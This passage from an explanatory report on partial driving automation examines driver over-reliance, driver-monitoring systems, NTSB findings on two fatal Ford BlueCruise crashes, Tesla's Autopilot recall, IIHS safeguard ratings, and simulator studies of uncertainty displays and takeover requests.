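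The reports also do not measure over-reliance. If FSD was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the Katy crash, then under the rules that crash goes in the same count as crashes in which a driver was reading a message.

### Drivers asleep on video

Some over-reliance becomes public without a crash. NBC News found 43 videos that appear to show people asleep in the driver's seat of moving Teslas, including 17 posted in 2026. In September, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in a letter asking the government what it knew about such behaviour. His office's *Krishnamoorthi Demands NHTSA Action After Tesla Drivers Caught Sleeping Behind the Wheel* (2026) adds that NBC described videos of drivers using laptops or watching films with FSD on.

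If even a few of the videos of Tesla drivers who appear to be asleep are genuine, a Tesla can keep driving for a while with nobody supervising it. The videos can't show how common this is, because people film and share what is unusual, and nobody knows how many trips went unfilmed. A passer-by's clip also may not show whether the system was on, and a driver with closed eyes may be pretending.

Videos also over-represent trips on which the automation worked. A person who falls asleep in an ordinary car usually leaves the lane within seconds, so there is little time to film them. In some of these clips, the automation may have prevented a crash, but it may also have made it easier for a tired person to set off or keep going. Krishnamoorthi's letter raises this second possibility, citing a WIRED report that Tesla had begun showing drowsy drivers the message "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused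 with FSD", which recommends the system to people in a poor state to supervise it.

### Whether partial automation reduces crashes

Unlike investigations and videos, crash-rate studies include the trips on which nothing happened. In a 2024 study summarised by the NTSB, Jessica Cicchino of IIHS compared Nissan and BMW cars that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as automatic emergency braking. After adjusting for other differences, including headlight quality, Cicchino found that partial automation did not lower crash rates. IIHS regards it as a convenience rather than a safety feature. Its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, has also found little sign of an added benefit in insurance claims.

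Automatic braking and collision warnings reduce crashes, and cars with partial automation usually have both. An owner may therefore credit the steering assistance with a safety benefit that comes from those two systems.

Partial automation could still be harmful when it is on, even though these studies found no difference. They compare cars that have the system with cars that lack it, and owners may use it for only a small part of their driving. If it ran for a tenth of all miles and halved the crash rate during them, total crashes would fall by about 5 per cent, which is hard to detect. A 50 per cent increase in the crash rate during those miles would be equally hard to detect. Two effects could also cancel out if lane centring saves some drivers who would have drifted off the road while over-reliance kills others. The IIHS comparison covered Nissans from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013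 to 2017, so it cannot settle the question for the hands-free systems now on sale.

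## How cars monitor drivers, and whether this corrects trust

Most Level 2 cars have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to check whether the driver is still supervising and warns her if she isn't. The system detects signs of reliance, such as hands off the wheel or eyes off the road. A driver who responds to the warnings may have learned that she trusted the car too much, or she may only have learned how to stop them.

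### From sensor to lockout

The simplest sensor measures torque, the small turning force that a hand exerts on the steering wheel. It can miss a relaxed hand, because a driver can hold the wheel without turning it. A touch-sensitive rim detects the hand itself but gives no information about the eyes. A camera aimed at the driver's face comes closest to measuring attention, because software can estimate from the eyes and head where the driver is looking.

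Ford's BlueCruise shows how the later steps work. The NTSB describes the version in the 2022 Mustang Mach-E, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways that Ford has mapped. A camera on the steering column follows the driver's gaze, and software assigns it to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen, the instruments or a footwell. The software counts drivers as attentive only when their gaze is in the windscreen zone.

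A timer runs while the driver's gaze is in any other zone. After five seconds, the car displays a warning on the instrument panel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instruments, the car delays the chime by another three seconds. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car gives a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel. Finally, the car brakes to 10 km/h, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines. Some systems then lock the driver out. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3, Autopilot stayed unavailable for the rest of the trip.

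BlueCruise also has a mode for other roads, in which the driver must hold the wheel. In this mode, the car checks steering torque as well as gaze, and it first warns the driver about their hands after 15 seconds without steering input.

These limits depend on what the driver is doing, not on how well the car can handle the road. BlueCruise let drivers look away for the same five seconds on an empty, straight road as in roadworks. A driver can therefore learn from its warnings how long she may look away, but not where the system is likely to fail. The warnings do little to make her trust more specific, in Lee and See's sense of the term.

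### Five seconds in San Antonio

On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mach-E with BlueCruise on was travelling at 74.7 mph on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, when it approached a Honda stopped in its lane. The car in front swerved around the Honda, but the Ford hit it without braking or steering, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver had been following directions on the car's central console to a charging station. The monitoring system recorded his gaze over the last five seconds before the crash.

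| Time before impact | Driver looked at | Length | Five-second timer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 s | Console | 1.4 s | Runs |
| 3.6 to 3.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | Resets |
| 3.2 to 1.6 s | Console | 1.6 s | Runs |
| 1.6 to 1.2 s | Road | 0.4 s | Resets |
| 1.2 to 0.2 s | Console | 1.0 s | Runs |
| 0.2 to 0 s | Road | 0.2 s | Resets |

The car covered 167 metres in those five seconds, and he looked away for four of them. No warning came, because any look at the windscreen of at least 0.2 seconds reset the timer. The software rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. The NTSB concluded that his looks at the road were too short for him to recognise the Honda as a hazard.

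He could not count on the car to stop, either. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control would not slow for a vehicle that the sensors had never detected moving. Ford had set it this way because signs and bridges could cause false alarms. The owner's manual did not mention this limit. Ford also told investigators that it would not expect that generation of emergency braking to respond to a stationary car in such conditions. The NTSB says that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in the crash, but it is hard to see how an owner would have learned about the 65 mph limit.

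Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, expects cars seeking its top ratings to warn drivers who look away from the road for more than three seconds at a time. The cars must also warn drivers whose repeated looks away total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. That count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds.

The San Antonio driver had received two warnings, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after he had looked away for five or eight seconds. Counting those periods and the final four seconds, the NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That estimate is well over Euro NCAP's 10-second limit, and none of his last three looks at the road was long enough to reset the count.

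It is less certain whether the rule would have produced a useful warning. Most of the look away before the warning at 29 seconds happened before the 30-second period began. Counting only the time within that period, the known looks away add up to only 10 to 13 seconds. The records also don't show whether he looked at the road for two seconds after the second warning. If he did, the count restarted and could not have reached 10 seconds again before the crash. If he did not, a warning might have come in time, or with only two or three seconds left.

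The three-second limit would have helped more predictably, because each of his two warnings would have come at least two seconds earlier. But he got a warning eight seconds before the crash, and three seconds later he was looking at the console. Another warning might have saved the Honda's driver, or it might only have prompted another glance at the road.

### A phone in the line of sight

Eight days later, another Mach-E with BlueCruise on hit two stationary cars in roadworks in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. It was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone. According to the monitoring data, the Ford's driver had looked towards the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A camera image from two seconds before the impact shows her sitting upright with her eyes open, holding a rectangular object at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB concluded that she was probably using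 a phone. She was also impaired by alcohol, which Ford's system did not check for.

Investigators recreated her position in a parked Mach-E. They asked a man to look at a phone held where the object had been, first upright and then sideways. Both times the software classified him as looking at the windscreen. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly classified him as looking at the instruments.

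The phone affected the result because it stuck up into his view of the road. The camera estimates the direction of a driver's gaze but not how far away she is focusing, and from the steering column it could not see anything between the wheel and the windscreen. This test with one man in a parked car shows that the Philadelphia driver could have read her phone without getting a warning, but it cannot establish what she was looking at.

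The problems in the two crashes need different fixes. In San Antonio the software classified the driver's gaze correctly, and a stricter timer could have used that information. In Philadelphia the classification was probably wrong, so no timer would have helped. Euro NCAP's requirements may not fully cover the Philadelphia case. As the NTSB describes them, cars must detect a phone held at the upper left or right of the wheel, just below the view through the windscreen. A car could perhaps meet that requirement and still miss a phone held higher.

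Even a perfect gaze tracker would miss some over-trust, because a driver can watch the road, see a hazard, and still crash by expecting the automation to respond to it. The NTSB cites a 2018 study of such drivers by Victor and colleagues.

### What new Autopilot users learned from the warnings

A study by IIHS and MIT's AgeLab tracked how drivers responded to these warnings over time. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot at that time relied entirely on a torque sensor to detect hands on the wheel. If the sensor detected no hands for a short time, the central display showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. Drivers who did not respond got increasingly urgent alarms. If they still did not respond, Autopilot slowed the car to a stop and locked them out of the system.

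In just over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. In about half of these, they had at least one hand on the wheel but were not turning it enough for the sensor to detect it. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen of those ended in a lockout, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16.

By the fourth week, drivers were getting 26 per cent more first reminders per 1,000 miles than in the first week, but 64 per cent fewer escalations, and they silenced the first reminders about half a second sooner. Yet during each warning, and in the ten seconds before and after it, they did more secondary tasks than in the first week, looked away from the road more, and had both hands off the wheel more often. They also let go of the wheel sooner once a warning stopped.

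Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, considers escalating reminders very effective at changing what drivers do. The fall in escalations supports this, and it matters for safety because long lapses are more dangerous than short ones. But Mueller adds that the new behaviour has to mean more attentive driving, which these results do not show. IIHS president David Harkey thinks drivers will nudge the wheel every few seconds if they learn that this counts as paying attention.

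First reminders became more frequent, and drivers became less attentive around each one. If the warnings had corrected the drivers' trust, first reminders should have become rarer, because people would have kept hold of the wheel and watched the road without prompting, and attention around each reminder should have increased. Both results suggest that the drivers were learning to satisfy the monitor.

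The study is too small to be conclusive. Half of the warnings went to people who were holding the wheel, so some of the rise in reminders may reflect only a lighter grip. The study measured attention only in the seconds around each warning, so it cannot show whether drivers became less attentive over the whole trip. If the driver with 12 lockouts simply learned to respond, that person may also account for much of the fall in escalations.

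There was also no group that drove without reminders. Drivers in some of the Volvo trials grew more distracted over a month too, and these 14 people might have done worse without the reminders. If so, the reminders limited their reliance but did not necessarily correct their trust, and the published results do not cover trust.

A more direct test would be to turn off the reminders after a month, on a closed track or in a simulator. Drivers who understood the car's limits would keep watching the road, while those who had only learned to satisfy the monitor would soon stop.

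### When satisfying the monitor is enough

This distinction matters more for some sensors than for others. A driver can satisfy a torque sensor by nudging the wheel while she reads a message. A strict camera system requires her to look at the road, which is a large part of supervising the car, so it could make her safer even if she still trusted the car too much.

BlueCruise warned drivers after they had looked away for five seconds, but a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer, so a driver could in theory look away for 96 per cent of the time without a warning. Euro NCAP's rule on repeated looks is tighter, but it would still allow almost 10 seconds away for every two on the road, or about 83 per cent. Hardly anyone drives like that for long, but the figures show that both rules detect only severe inattention, so a lack of warnings does not mean that a driver is supervising well.

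A driver who still trusts the car too much is safe only as long as the monitoring works. She may rent a car with weaker monitoring, and some owners bypass the monitoring in their cars. A driver who understood how the car could fail would have less reason to bypass it.

### The Tesla recall

The largest attempt to strengthen monitoring in cars already on the road was Tesla's recall of December 2023. Tesla conceded in its filing that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA (2024) listed in a letter to Tesla the following May.

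| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers do not realise that the automatic steering has switched off | An optional setting that switches off cruise control at the same time, so that the car slows noticeably |
| Drivers use Autopilot away from motorways | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls, such as traffic lights |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as Autopilot is on | Closer monitoring just after activation |
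| Drivers are repeatedly inattentive | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available |
| Warnings are hard to see | Larger text, higher on the central screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

The suspension penalizes inattention but doesn't show drivers what Autopilot can do. Drivers who notice the stricter checks near traffic lights, however, could learn that Autopilot needs closer supervision there.

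NHTSA was not convinced that the remedy was adequate and opened a follow-up investigation in April 2024. By early May it had identified 20 crashes of cars with the update installed. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip, and five happened after drivers accidentally overrode the steering, so the update had not eliminated any of the three types of crash in the original investigation. The agency's test centre also covered the cabin camera and found no difference in when warnings began with the old and new software.

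The agency also questioned how permanent some of the changes were. Tesla had already altered the sensitivity of the checks that follow activation. The setting meant to prevent confusion about the steering was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could switch it on or off while driving.

Twenty crashes in under five months could have happened even if the remedy worked, because an update that halved the crash rate would still leave many crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla for weekly mileage with and without the update, which would allow a fairer comparison of crash rates. Other updates that Tesla released over the same period, including one to reduce crashes on wet roads, could also have affected those rates.

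By January 2026 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8 per cent, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few recalls that required a visit to a garage could match that rate. But the figure does not measure whether drivers of the updated cars now pay more attention.

### American ratings and European rules

In the United States, federal rules do not specify how well a Level 2 car must monitor its driver. In 2020 the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop standards together, but SAE International never replied. In July 2025 NHTSA told investigators that it had enough expertise to write standards without SAE International, though it had not yet proposed any.

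After the two Ford crashes, the NTSB (2026) tried again, with six new recommendations.

- NHTSA should require every new car with Level 2 automation to have a monitoring system that counts repeated short looks away, distinguishes the road from a phone held in front of it, and warns early enough to keep looks away short.
- NHTSA should require these cars to record whether the automation was available and switched on, which warnings the driver received, and any system faults.
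- NHTSA should require them to notify the manufacturer automatically of crashes that it must report.
- Ford should make the same improvements to driver monitoring in its new cars.
- Ford should prevent drivers from using BlueCruise with automatic emergency braking switched off, and do more to limit speeding. In the crashed cars, drivers could set the speed-limiting cruise control to as much as 20 mph above the limit, or leave it off altogether.
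- The Department of Transportation should publish guidelines for Level 2 systems, covering maximum speeds and designs that keep drivers engaged.

Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations, according to CBT News. They apply to new cars, so they would not help people who already own a Mach-E like the two that crashed. NHTSA's investigation of BlueCruise could lead to a recall of existing cars. In a June 2025 letter to Ford, NHTSA (2025) said it knew of four frontal collisions, including the two fatal ones.

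Without a federal standard, American buyers have had to depend on ratings. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) covers 14 systems from nine manufacturers. Lexus's Teammate earned an "acceptable" rating, two systems were "marginal", and 11 were "poor". The 11 included both of Tesla's systems, which IIHS tested with software from before the recall.

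To meet the IIHS requirements, a car must give a disengaged driver two kinds of warning within 10 seconds. By 20 seconds it must add a third kind or begin slowing down, and in any case it must begin slowing within 35 seconds. It must then call for help and keep the automation off for the rest of the drive. When a test driver looked away while holding a phone-sized foam block, Teammate gave its first warnings after four seconds and began slowing the car after 16. Seven systems had not given two kinds of warning even after 15 seconds, in which a car at 70 mph travels nearly half a kilometre.

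Ford's BlueCruise met all the requirements for attention reminders and nearly met those for monitoring, although the Mach-E's overall rating was poor. But the published description of the reminder test involves a driver who looks away continuously, whereas the San Antonio driver kept looking up for a fraction of a second. A car can therefore do well in this kind of test and still give no warning to a driver who behaves as he did.

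Harkey pointed out that at least one system did well in each category, so the remedies already existed, and some might need only a software update. But the incentive to adopt them is weaker than it could be. Under the requirements in IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026), a car can win the basic Top Safety Pick award on its crash tests, headlights and pedestrian protection technology, whatever its safeguard rating. Euro NCAP, by contrast, requires eye-tracking for its top ratings.

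European Union law goes further because manufacturers must comply with it. According to the NTSB, it has required systems that warn of distraction in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. These systems must track the driver's gaze whether the driver or the car is steering. The requirement should reach many people who would never look up a safety rating. It may do less to calibrate trust, because a driver who gets the same warning with the automation off has no reason to see it as information about the automation.

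### Letting the driver steer

A warning comes after a driver's attention has lapsed. Some carmakers also try to keep drivers involved through cooperative steering, which lets the driver move the car within its lane without switching the system off. Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist work this way. Tesla's Autopilot stops steering when the driver steers, and the driver must switch it back on. General Motors' Super Cruise also stops, but can resume once the driver has returned the car to the centre of the lane and let go of the wheel.

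IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 regular users of these four systems. Respondents watched videos filmed from behind the wheel with the automation on and said what they would do. One video showed a clear road. In another, their car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. In a third, the pickup and trailer had been weaving in and out of their lane.

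Owners of cooperative systems were 40 per cent less likely than the others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel while passing the steady trailer, and 48 per cent less likely while passing the weaving one. They were also more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, by 26 per cent for the steady trailer and 29 per cent for the weaving one. On the clear road, the two groups gave similar answers about keeping their hands off the wheel.

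That last result makes it less likely that Ford and Nissan simply attract more cautious buyers, who would presumably hold the wheel more often everywhere. Hands-free driving cannot easily explain the gap either, because each group included one hands-free system and one that requires hands on the wheel. But the survey compared owners of four brands rather than assigning people to systems at random. It also recorded what people said they would do about a trailer in a video, and they may act differently on the road.

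Most owners in both groups believed that their system kept steering along with them, even when it did not, so the difference in their answers probably did not come from knowing how their cars worked. Mueller suspects that people become reluctant to steer when they have to reactivate the system each time they do. If so, a design can change reliance without changing what drivers believe.

Shared steering might also affect trust itself. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura on systems that yield to a light touch and therefore hold the centre of the lane less precisely. Drivers can feel the car wander a little, which discourages them from relying on it too much. They regain some of the everyday feedback that a smoother system removes, without having to wait for a dangerous mistake.

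The effect depends on drivers having their hands on the wheel. BlueCruise allowed cooperative steering in both fatal Ford crashes, but the San Antonio driver was not touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver seems to have been resting her forearms on it.

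## Displays that show what the car can do and how sure it is

A display about the car itself, unlike an attention warning, can help a driver judge where the system is likely to fail. These displays carry four kinds of message.

| Message | Example | How it could improve reliance | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which mode is on | A green steering-wheel icon while the car steers | The driver takes the wheel when the icon goes out | She misses a small change in the icon |
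| What the car perceives | A picture of the vehicles its sensors have detected | She notices that a cyclist is missing from the picture | The picture impresses her and raises her trust in everything the car does |
| Why it acts | "Slowing for roadworks" | She learns which situations the car responds to | A plausible reason makes a mistake look competent |
| How reliable it is now | A bar that shrinks in fog | She looks up before the car fails | The bar stays full because the software has not detected a problem |

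### Telling the modes apart

Mode confusion is a mistaken belief about which functions are on. It probably explains many of the crashes in which Tesla drivers accidentally switched off Autopilot's steering while cruise control stayed on. Because the car kept its speed, little seemed to have changed.

Displays make this mistake easier when different modes look alike. Carsten and Martens (2018), in *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, reviewed the Level 2 cars then on sale. In the Volvo S90 and the Mercedes E-Class, a steering-wheel icon changed from green to grey when the system was on but not working properly. When automatic steering dropped out, some cars sounded a warning, some did so only when the driver's hands were off the wheel, and some only changed the icon. A driver who was properly watching the road would probably miss a silent change until the car began to drift.

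Makers also used colours differently. In some cars, a yellow steering wheel meant that the system was on, while in the BMW 7 Series it meant that drivers had to put their hands back on the wheel. Someone who switches between her own car and a rental could easily misread it.

Carsten and Martens want the car to make a sound whenever the automation drops out. They do not think displaying the SAE level would help, because drivers want to know whether the car will change lanes or cope with a roundabout. Even a list of functions would be incomplete, because a car that takes a bend safely behind a slower vehicle may run wide on the same bend when the lane ahead is empty.

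### Trusting less and trusting differently

A mode display can stop a driver from relying on a function that is off. To know how far to rely on one that is on, she needs information about its reliability at that moment. A simple measure of whether a display helps with this is:

D = R(reliable) − R(unreliable)

R(reliable) is how much drivers rely on the system in conditions it handles well, and R(unreliable) is how much they rely on it in conditions it handles badly. The same subtraction works for trust ratings. In the invented example below, reliance is the percentage of time that drivers of a Level 3 car spend watching a film. They drive for equal time on clear roads and in fog, where the car often needs help.

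| Display | Clear road | Fog | Average | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Animated picture of the traffic | 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Constant reminder that the system can fail | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Scale that falls as fog thickens | 75 | 35 | 55 | 40 |

The animated picture raises average reliance by 15 points, and trust ratings would probably rise with it. But D stays at zero, because drivers still rely on the car equally in fog and clear air. The constant reminder makes drivers more cautious without making them better at telling when caution is needed. Only the scale improves calibration, and it slightly lowers average reliance.

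D compares conditions without showing whether the level in either is right, a weakness Wischnewski and colleagues found in most of the studies they reviewed. Drivers who watch the film for 95 per cent of the time on clear roads and 65 per cent in fog have a D of 30, but may still be looking away far too much in fog. Some laboratory studies avoid this problem by calculating the ideal behaviour, but nobody has a comparable figure for film-watching on a foggy motorway. In one laboratory study, people searched images for dangerous vehicles and earned credit for speed and accuracy, which let the researchers calculate how many images participants should have left to an automated aid.

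At Level 2 the driver must watch the road in all conditions, so a display that encouraged her to look away in clear weather would be harmful even if it raised D. Researchers could instead measure whether she puts her hands on the wheel and a foot near the brake as conditions worsen.

### Three experiments on uncertainty displays

In 2013 Tove Helldin and colleagues tested 59 Swedish drivers in a simulated car that drove itself through snow. One group saw seven bars in the instrument cluster showing how well the car could cope, and the other group saw none. Drivers with the bars spent less time looking at the road but took control faster when they had to. They also trusted the car less, which Helldin's team interpreted as better calibration. Lower trust alone doesn't show better calibration, because the constant reminder in the example above would also lower trust. Faster takeovers despite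 less time looking at the road are more promising evidence, because they suggest that drivers used the bars to decide when to look up.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, got the opposite result for trust. Some drivers had a display with a schematic face that looked uncertain when the situation was unclear, and others did not. Each driver experienced both high and low reliability while doing secondary tasks. When the automation failed, drivers with the face had more time left before a collision. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, yet rated their trust in it higher. This too is a change in overall trust, which by itself is not evidence of calibration.

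Takeovers improved in both experiments, although average trust fell in one and rose in the other, so average trust is evidently a poor guide to whether a display is useful.

*Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) provides the clearest evidence that a display can change drivers' trust. Thirty-four people took a 20-minute motorway drive at 70 mph in a simulated Level 3 car while doing a visual search task on a tablet. Fog varied visibility in four steps, from about 1,000 metres down to 91. One group had a display showing an animated heartbeat and a number that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The screen flashed red for half a second at each increase. Near the end, in thick fog, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

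Trust ratings followed visibility only among drivers who had the heartbeat display. The other drivers could see the fog just as well, and the researchers had told them that automated systems can fail, but they apparently did not connect poor visibility with poor sensing. In clear conditions, the heartbeat group did not trust the car significantly more than the others did, so the display worked mainly by lowering trust in fog.

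People shown a number for uncertainty may simply convert it when asked to state their trust as a percentage, but the drivers' behaviour changed too. In the 40 seconds of thick fog before the takeover request, drivers with the heartbeat spent about 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road, and about 22 points less looking at the tablet, than in the clear 40 seconds before that. The other group's attention did not change significantly. During the takeover, the minimum time to collision averaged 2.8 seconds for drivers with the heartbeat and 1.6 seconds for the rest. Drivers with the heartbeat reacted only slightly sooner, and the difference was not significant, so the extra safety probably came from a better understanding of the traffic around them.

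The experiment favoured the display because the heartbeat always matched the fog exactly and the only failure came when the heartbeat was at its highest. All participants also went through the fog levels in the same order.

### What a display costs in attention

Watching the heartbeat took effort. Before the takeover request, drivers spent about 12 per cent of their time looking at it, and they completed fewer search tasks than the other group even when the air was clear. Some complained in interviews about having to check it constantly. An owner might soon stop checking, especially if the car rarely needed help. Earlier research had also found that people miss changes in such displays when they have to monitor them for long.

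Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, tried to solve this with a display that drivers can perceive without looking directly at it. A strip of light on the centre console grew and changed colour as uncertainty increased, and at the highest level it pulsed while the seat vibrated. Twenty-four people tried both this display and the heartbeat, and their trust followed the level of uncertainty with each. With the light strip, they looked at the road more when uncertainty was very high, stayed further from a collision after the takeover request, and found the task less demanding than with the heartbeat. Twenty of them preferred the light strip. One said of the heartbeat, "I wasn't confident that I would notice if a number on the display changed."

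Drivers still glanced at the strip, most often when it first lit up at a fairly low level of uncertainty, and they did not complete significantly more search tasks than with the heartbeat display. With both displays, drivers' own heartbeats became more regular at very high uncertainty, a sign of stress, although the heart sensors often came loose.

A single scale also cannot show which part of the driving is in doubt. In a third experiment, Kunze gave 20 people separate indications for steering and speed control, which in theory should make their trust more specific. Takeovers did not improve overall, and only about half the participants preferred the extra detail. Workload was a common concern. Kunze suggests letting drivers choose how much detail they see.

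### When the car is confident and wrong

Every reliability display depends on the car's own estimate, which can be wrong for the same reason that the driving fails. In several of the crashes that led to NHTSA's poor-visibility investigation, Tesla's software did not detect that glare or fog had degraded its cameras. A reliability bar based on that software would have stayed full. Carsten and Martens note that cars often showed the lane markings as detected and still drove out of the lane.

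The harm depends on how much drivers relax when the display shows no warning. Suppose that, without a display, drivers catch 80 of every 100 dangerous mistakes. With one, they catch 95 per cent of the mistakes it warns of but only 20 per cent of the rest. If it warns of 90 mistakes, drivers miss 4.5 of those and 8 of the other 10, or 12.5 in total, compared with 20 without a display. If it warns of only 70, they miss 3.5 of those and 24 of the other 30, or 27.5 in total. With these invented figures, the display has to warn of more than 80 per cent of dangerous mistakes to reduce the number drivers miss. A display that warned of fewer could still raise D, because drivers would rely less on the car whenever the display gave a warning.

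The car can display some limits without estimating anything. Above a certain speed, for example, Ford's cruise control was set to ignore stopped vehicles that its sensors had never detected moving. A plain message when the car passed that speed could have warned the driver in San Antonio. But a message that appears on every motorway trip soon becomes easy to ignore.

Too many warnings can also make people ignore the display. Kunze argues that a graded scale may reduce this problem because it can show a small rise in uncertainty without triggering an alarm.

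### Pictures of what the car perceives

Tesla's screen was the most detailed that Carsten and Martens reviewed. It showed the car in its lane, the types of lane marking, and the surrounding vehicles, including the one in front of the car ahead. Carsten and Martens thought the screen was better at building trust than at keeping a Level 2 driver ready to intervene. It shows only what the sensors have detected. The driver also needs to know what they have missed, and to find out, she has to take her eyes off the road to compare it with the screen.

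The picture also shows only what the car has detected, and detection is only one part of driving. A car can detect a parked van, draw it correctly and still pass too close to it because of a path-planning error. A driver who sees the van on the screen may reasonably but wrongly conclude that the car will pass it safely.

Displays on the windscreen could make the comparison easier by putting the markings over the real scene, where a pedestrian with no outline might stand out. They can also show predictions. A car may detect a cyclist with near certainty while its prediction of whether he will turn remains very uncertain. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) examines how showing such predictions affects trust, awareness of the situation and mental load. Kunze tested which visual effects people could put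 in order from low to high uncertainty. Changes of colour and animation worked consistently and were popular. These effects make the scale readable, but the level of uncertainty it shows can still be wrong.

### Explanations

In a 2015 study, Jeamin Koo and colleagues compared spoken messages in a simulated car that braked automatically. "How" messages described the action ("The car is braking"), and "why" messages gave the reason ("Obstacle ahead"). Drivers who heard only "how" messages drove poorly. Those who heard only "why" messages drove better, and people preferred these messages. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings.

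A driver can feel the car braking, so the "how" message tells her little, while "Obstacle ahead" gives her something to look for. The results concern how well people drove with the messages, and do not show that explanations help drivers recognise when the car has braked unnecessarily.

Research outside driving gives reason for caution about explanations. Kunze describes a 2003 experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people searched photographs for camouflaged soldiers with the help of an automated aid. Explaining why the aid might make errors increased people's trust in it and reliance on it, regardless of how reliable it was. Wischnewski and colleagues cite another study in which people with more information about how a system worked became worse at detecting and correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had too much to take in. Drivers may like an explanation for other reasons,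 but it improves calibration only if it helps them distinguish good decisions from bad ones.

### Displays that adapt to the driver

The displays described so far give every driver the same information. An adaptive display would estimate whether the driver trusts the car too much or too little, then choose what to show. Jeevanandam and Jain fitted their 2025 model of trust and reliance to individual drivers, using about eight minutes of data from each, which makes such adjustment conceivable. In their equation for trust, T(k+1) = a·T(k) + b·d(k) + c, the input d represents construction zones, but they note that it can also represent something the car controls, such as how much it reveals about itself.

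Suppose, with invented numbers, that a is 0.95, c is 0.04, and switching on an uncertainty display changes trust by −0.01 each second. Without the display, trust settles at 0.04 ÷ 0.05, or 0.8. With it on, trust falls towards 0.03 ÷ 0.05, or 0.6, but after 20 seconds it is still 0.67. The car would have to switch on the display well before the difficult stretch of road, so it would need to predict both the driver's trust and its own performance.

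Jeevanandam and Jain did not test a display, so the size of the effect is unknown. Adaptation could also make a display dishonest. If a car exaggerates its uncertainty to make a trusting driver more careful, she loses the accurate information she needs to calibrate her trust. Kunze's more modest proposal avoids this problem. A cabin camera checks where the driver is looking, and the car does not prompt her if she is already watching the road.

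### Spoken assistants

Assistants built on language models can combine several of these messages in a conversation. Feng points out in a 2026 review that one voice may give restaurant directions, explain a hazard and prepare the driver to take over. Good directions might therefore lead the driver to trust the car's driving more, even though different software may control it. Feng treats this as an untested possibility. Researchers could test it by varying the quality of the advice and the driving separately, then checking which determines whether people delegate a difficult manoeuvre.

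Small differences in wording also matter when a car generates speech. "Please look ahead" and "you can continue reading" give the driver different responsibilities, and a paraphrase can change how certain the car seems or what the driver may do. A fluent apology after a driving error might restore the driver's confidence before anyone has fixed the fault. Kunze cites observations of drivers who treated a speech system somewhat like a person, giving it a personality and holding it responsible for mistakes.

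Conversation takes time as well as attention. At 120 km/h, a car travels 133 metres during a four-second exchange, so a car that asks the driver whether she is ready needs a safe plan in case she does not answer. In one test-track study that Feng cites, conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they appeared, but the reported analysis does not establish whether they took over any better.

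### What production cars show, and what nobody has tested on the road

The cars that Carsten and Martens examined showed mainly the mode and, in some models, the detected lane markings or vehicles. Carmakers have since redesigned their screens, and Tesla's now also show pedestrians, traffic cones and traffic lights, but this is still information about the mode and what the car detects. The bars, the uncertain face and the heartbeat all come from simulator studies.

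There is almost no field evidence on whether any of these displays calibrates trust. Kunze describes a simulator study that followed people over five days of half-hour commutes in a Level 3 car. A centre-console display showed the status of each sensor in green, amber or red. When an emergency takeover came on the fourth day, drivers with this display were quicker to look at the road and put a hand on the wheel. This is evidence about readiness, but four days is too short to learn whether owners would still look at the display after a year.

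Tesla owners have had an on-screen picture of the traffic for much longer. Because they all have it, comparing brands cannot isolate its effect, just as it cannot isolate the effect of a system's name. A carmaker could measure a display's effect by adding a reliability scale to a random half of its cars through a software update, then comparing where drivers in the two groups look on clear roads and in fog.

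## Taking back control: how fast and how well drivers do it

A takeover is the change from the car driving to the person driving. Sometimes the car requests it, as a Level 3 car must when it reaches its limits. Other times the car makes a mistake or misses a hazard without alerting the driver, who has to notice the problem and take over. Level 2 drivers have to be ready for these unannounced failures.

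### From the alert to steady driving

If a Level 3 car asks a driver to take over before roadworks while she is reading on a tablet, she has to complete roughly six steps.

| Step | What the driver does | What researchers can record |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Hears the alert and stops reading | First eye movement away from the tablet |
| Look | Checks the road and the mirrors | First look at the road, mirror and shoulder checks |
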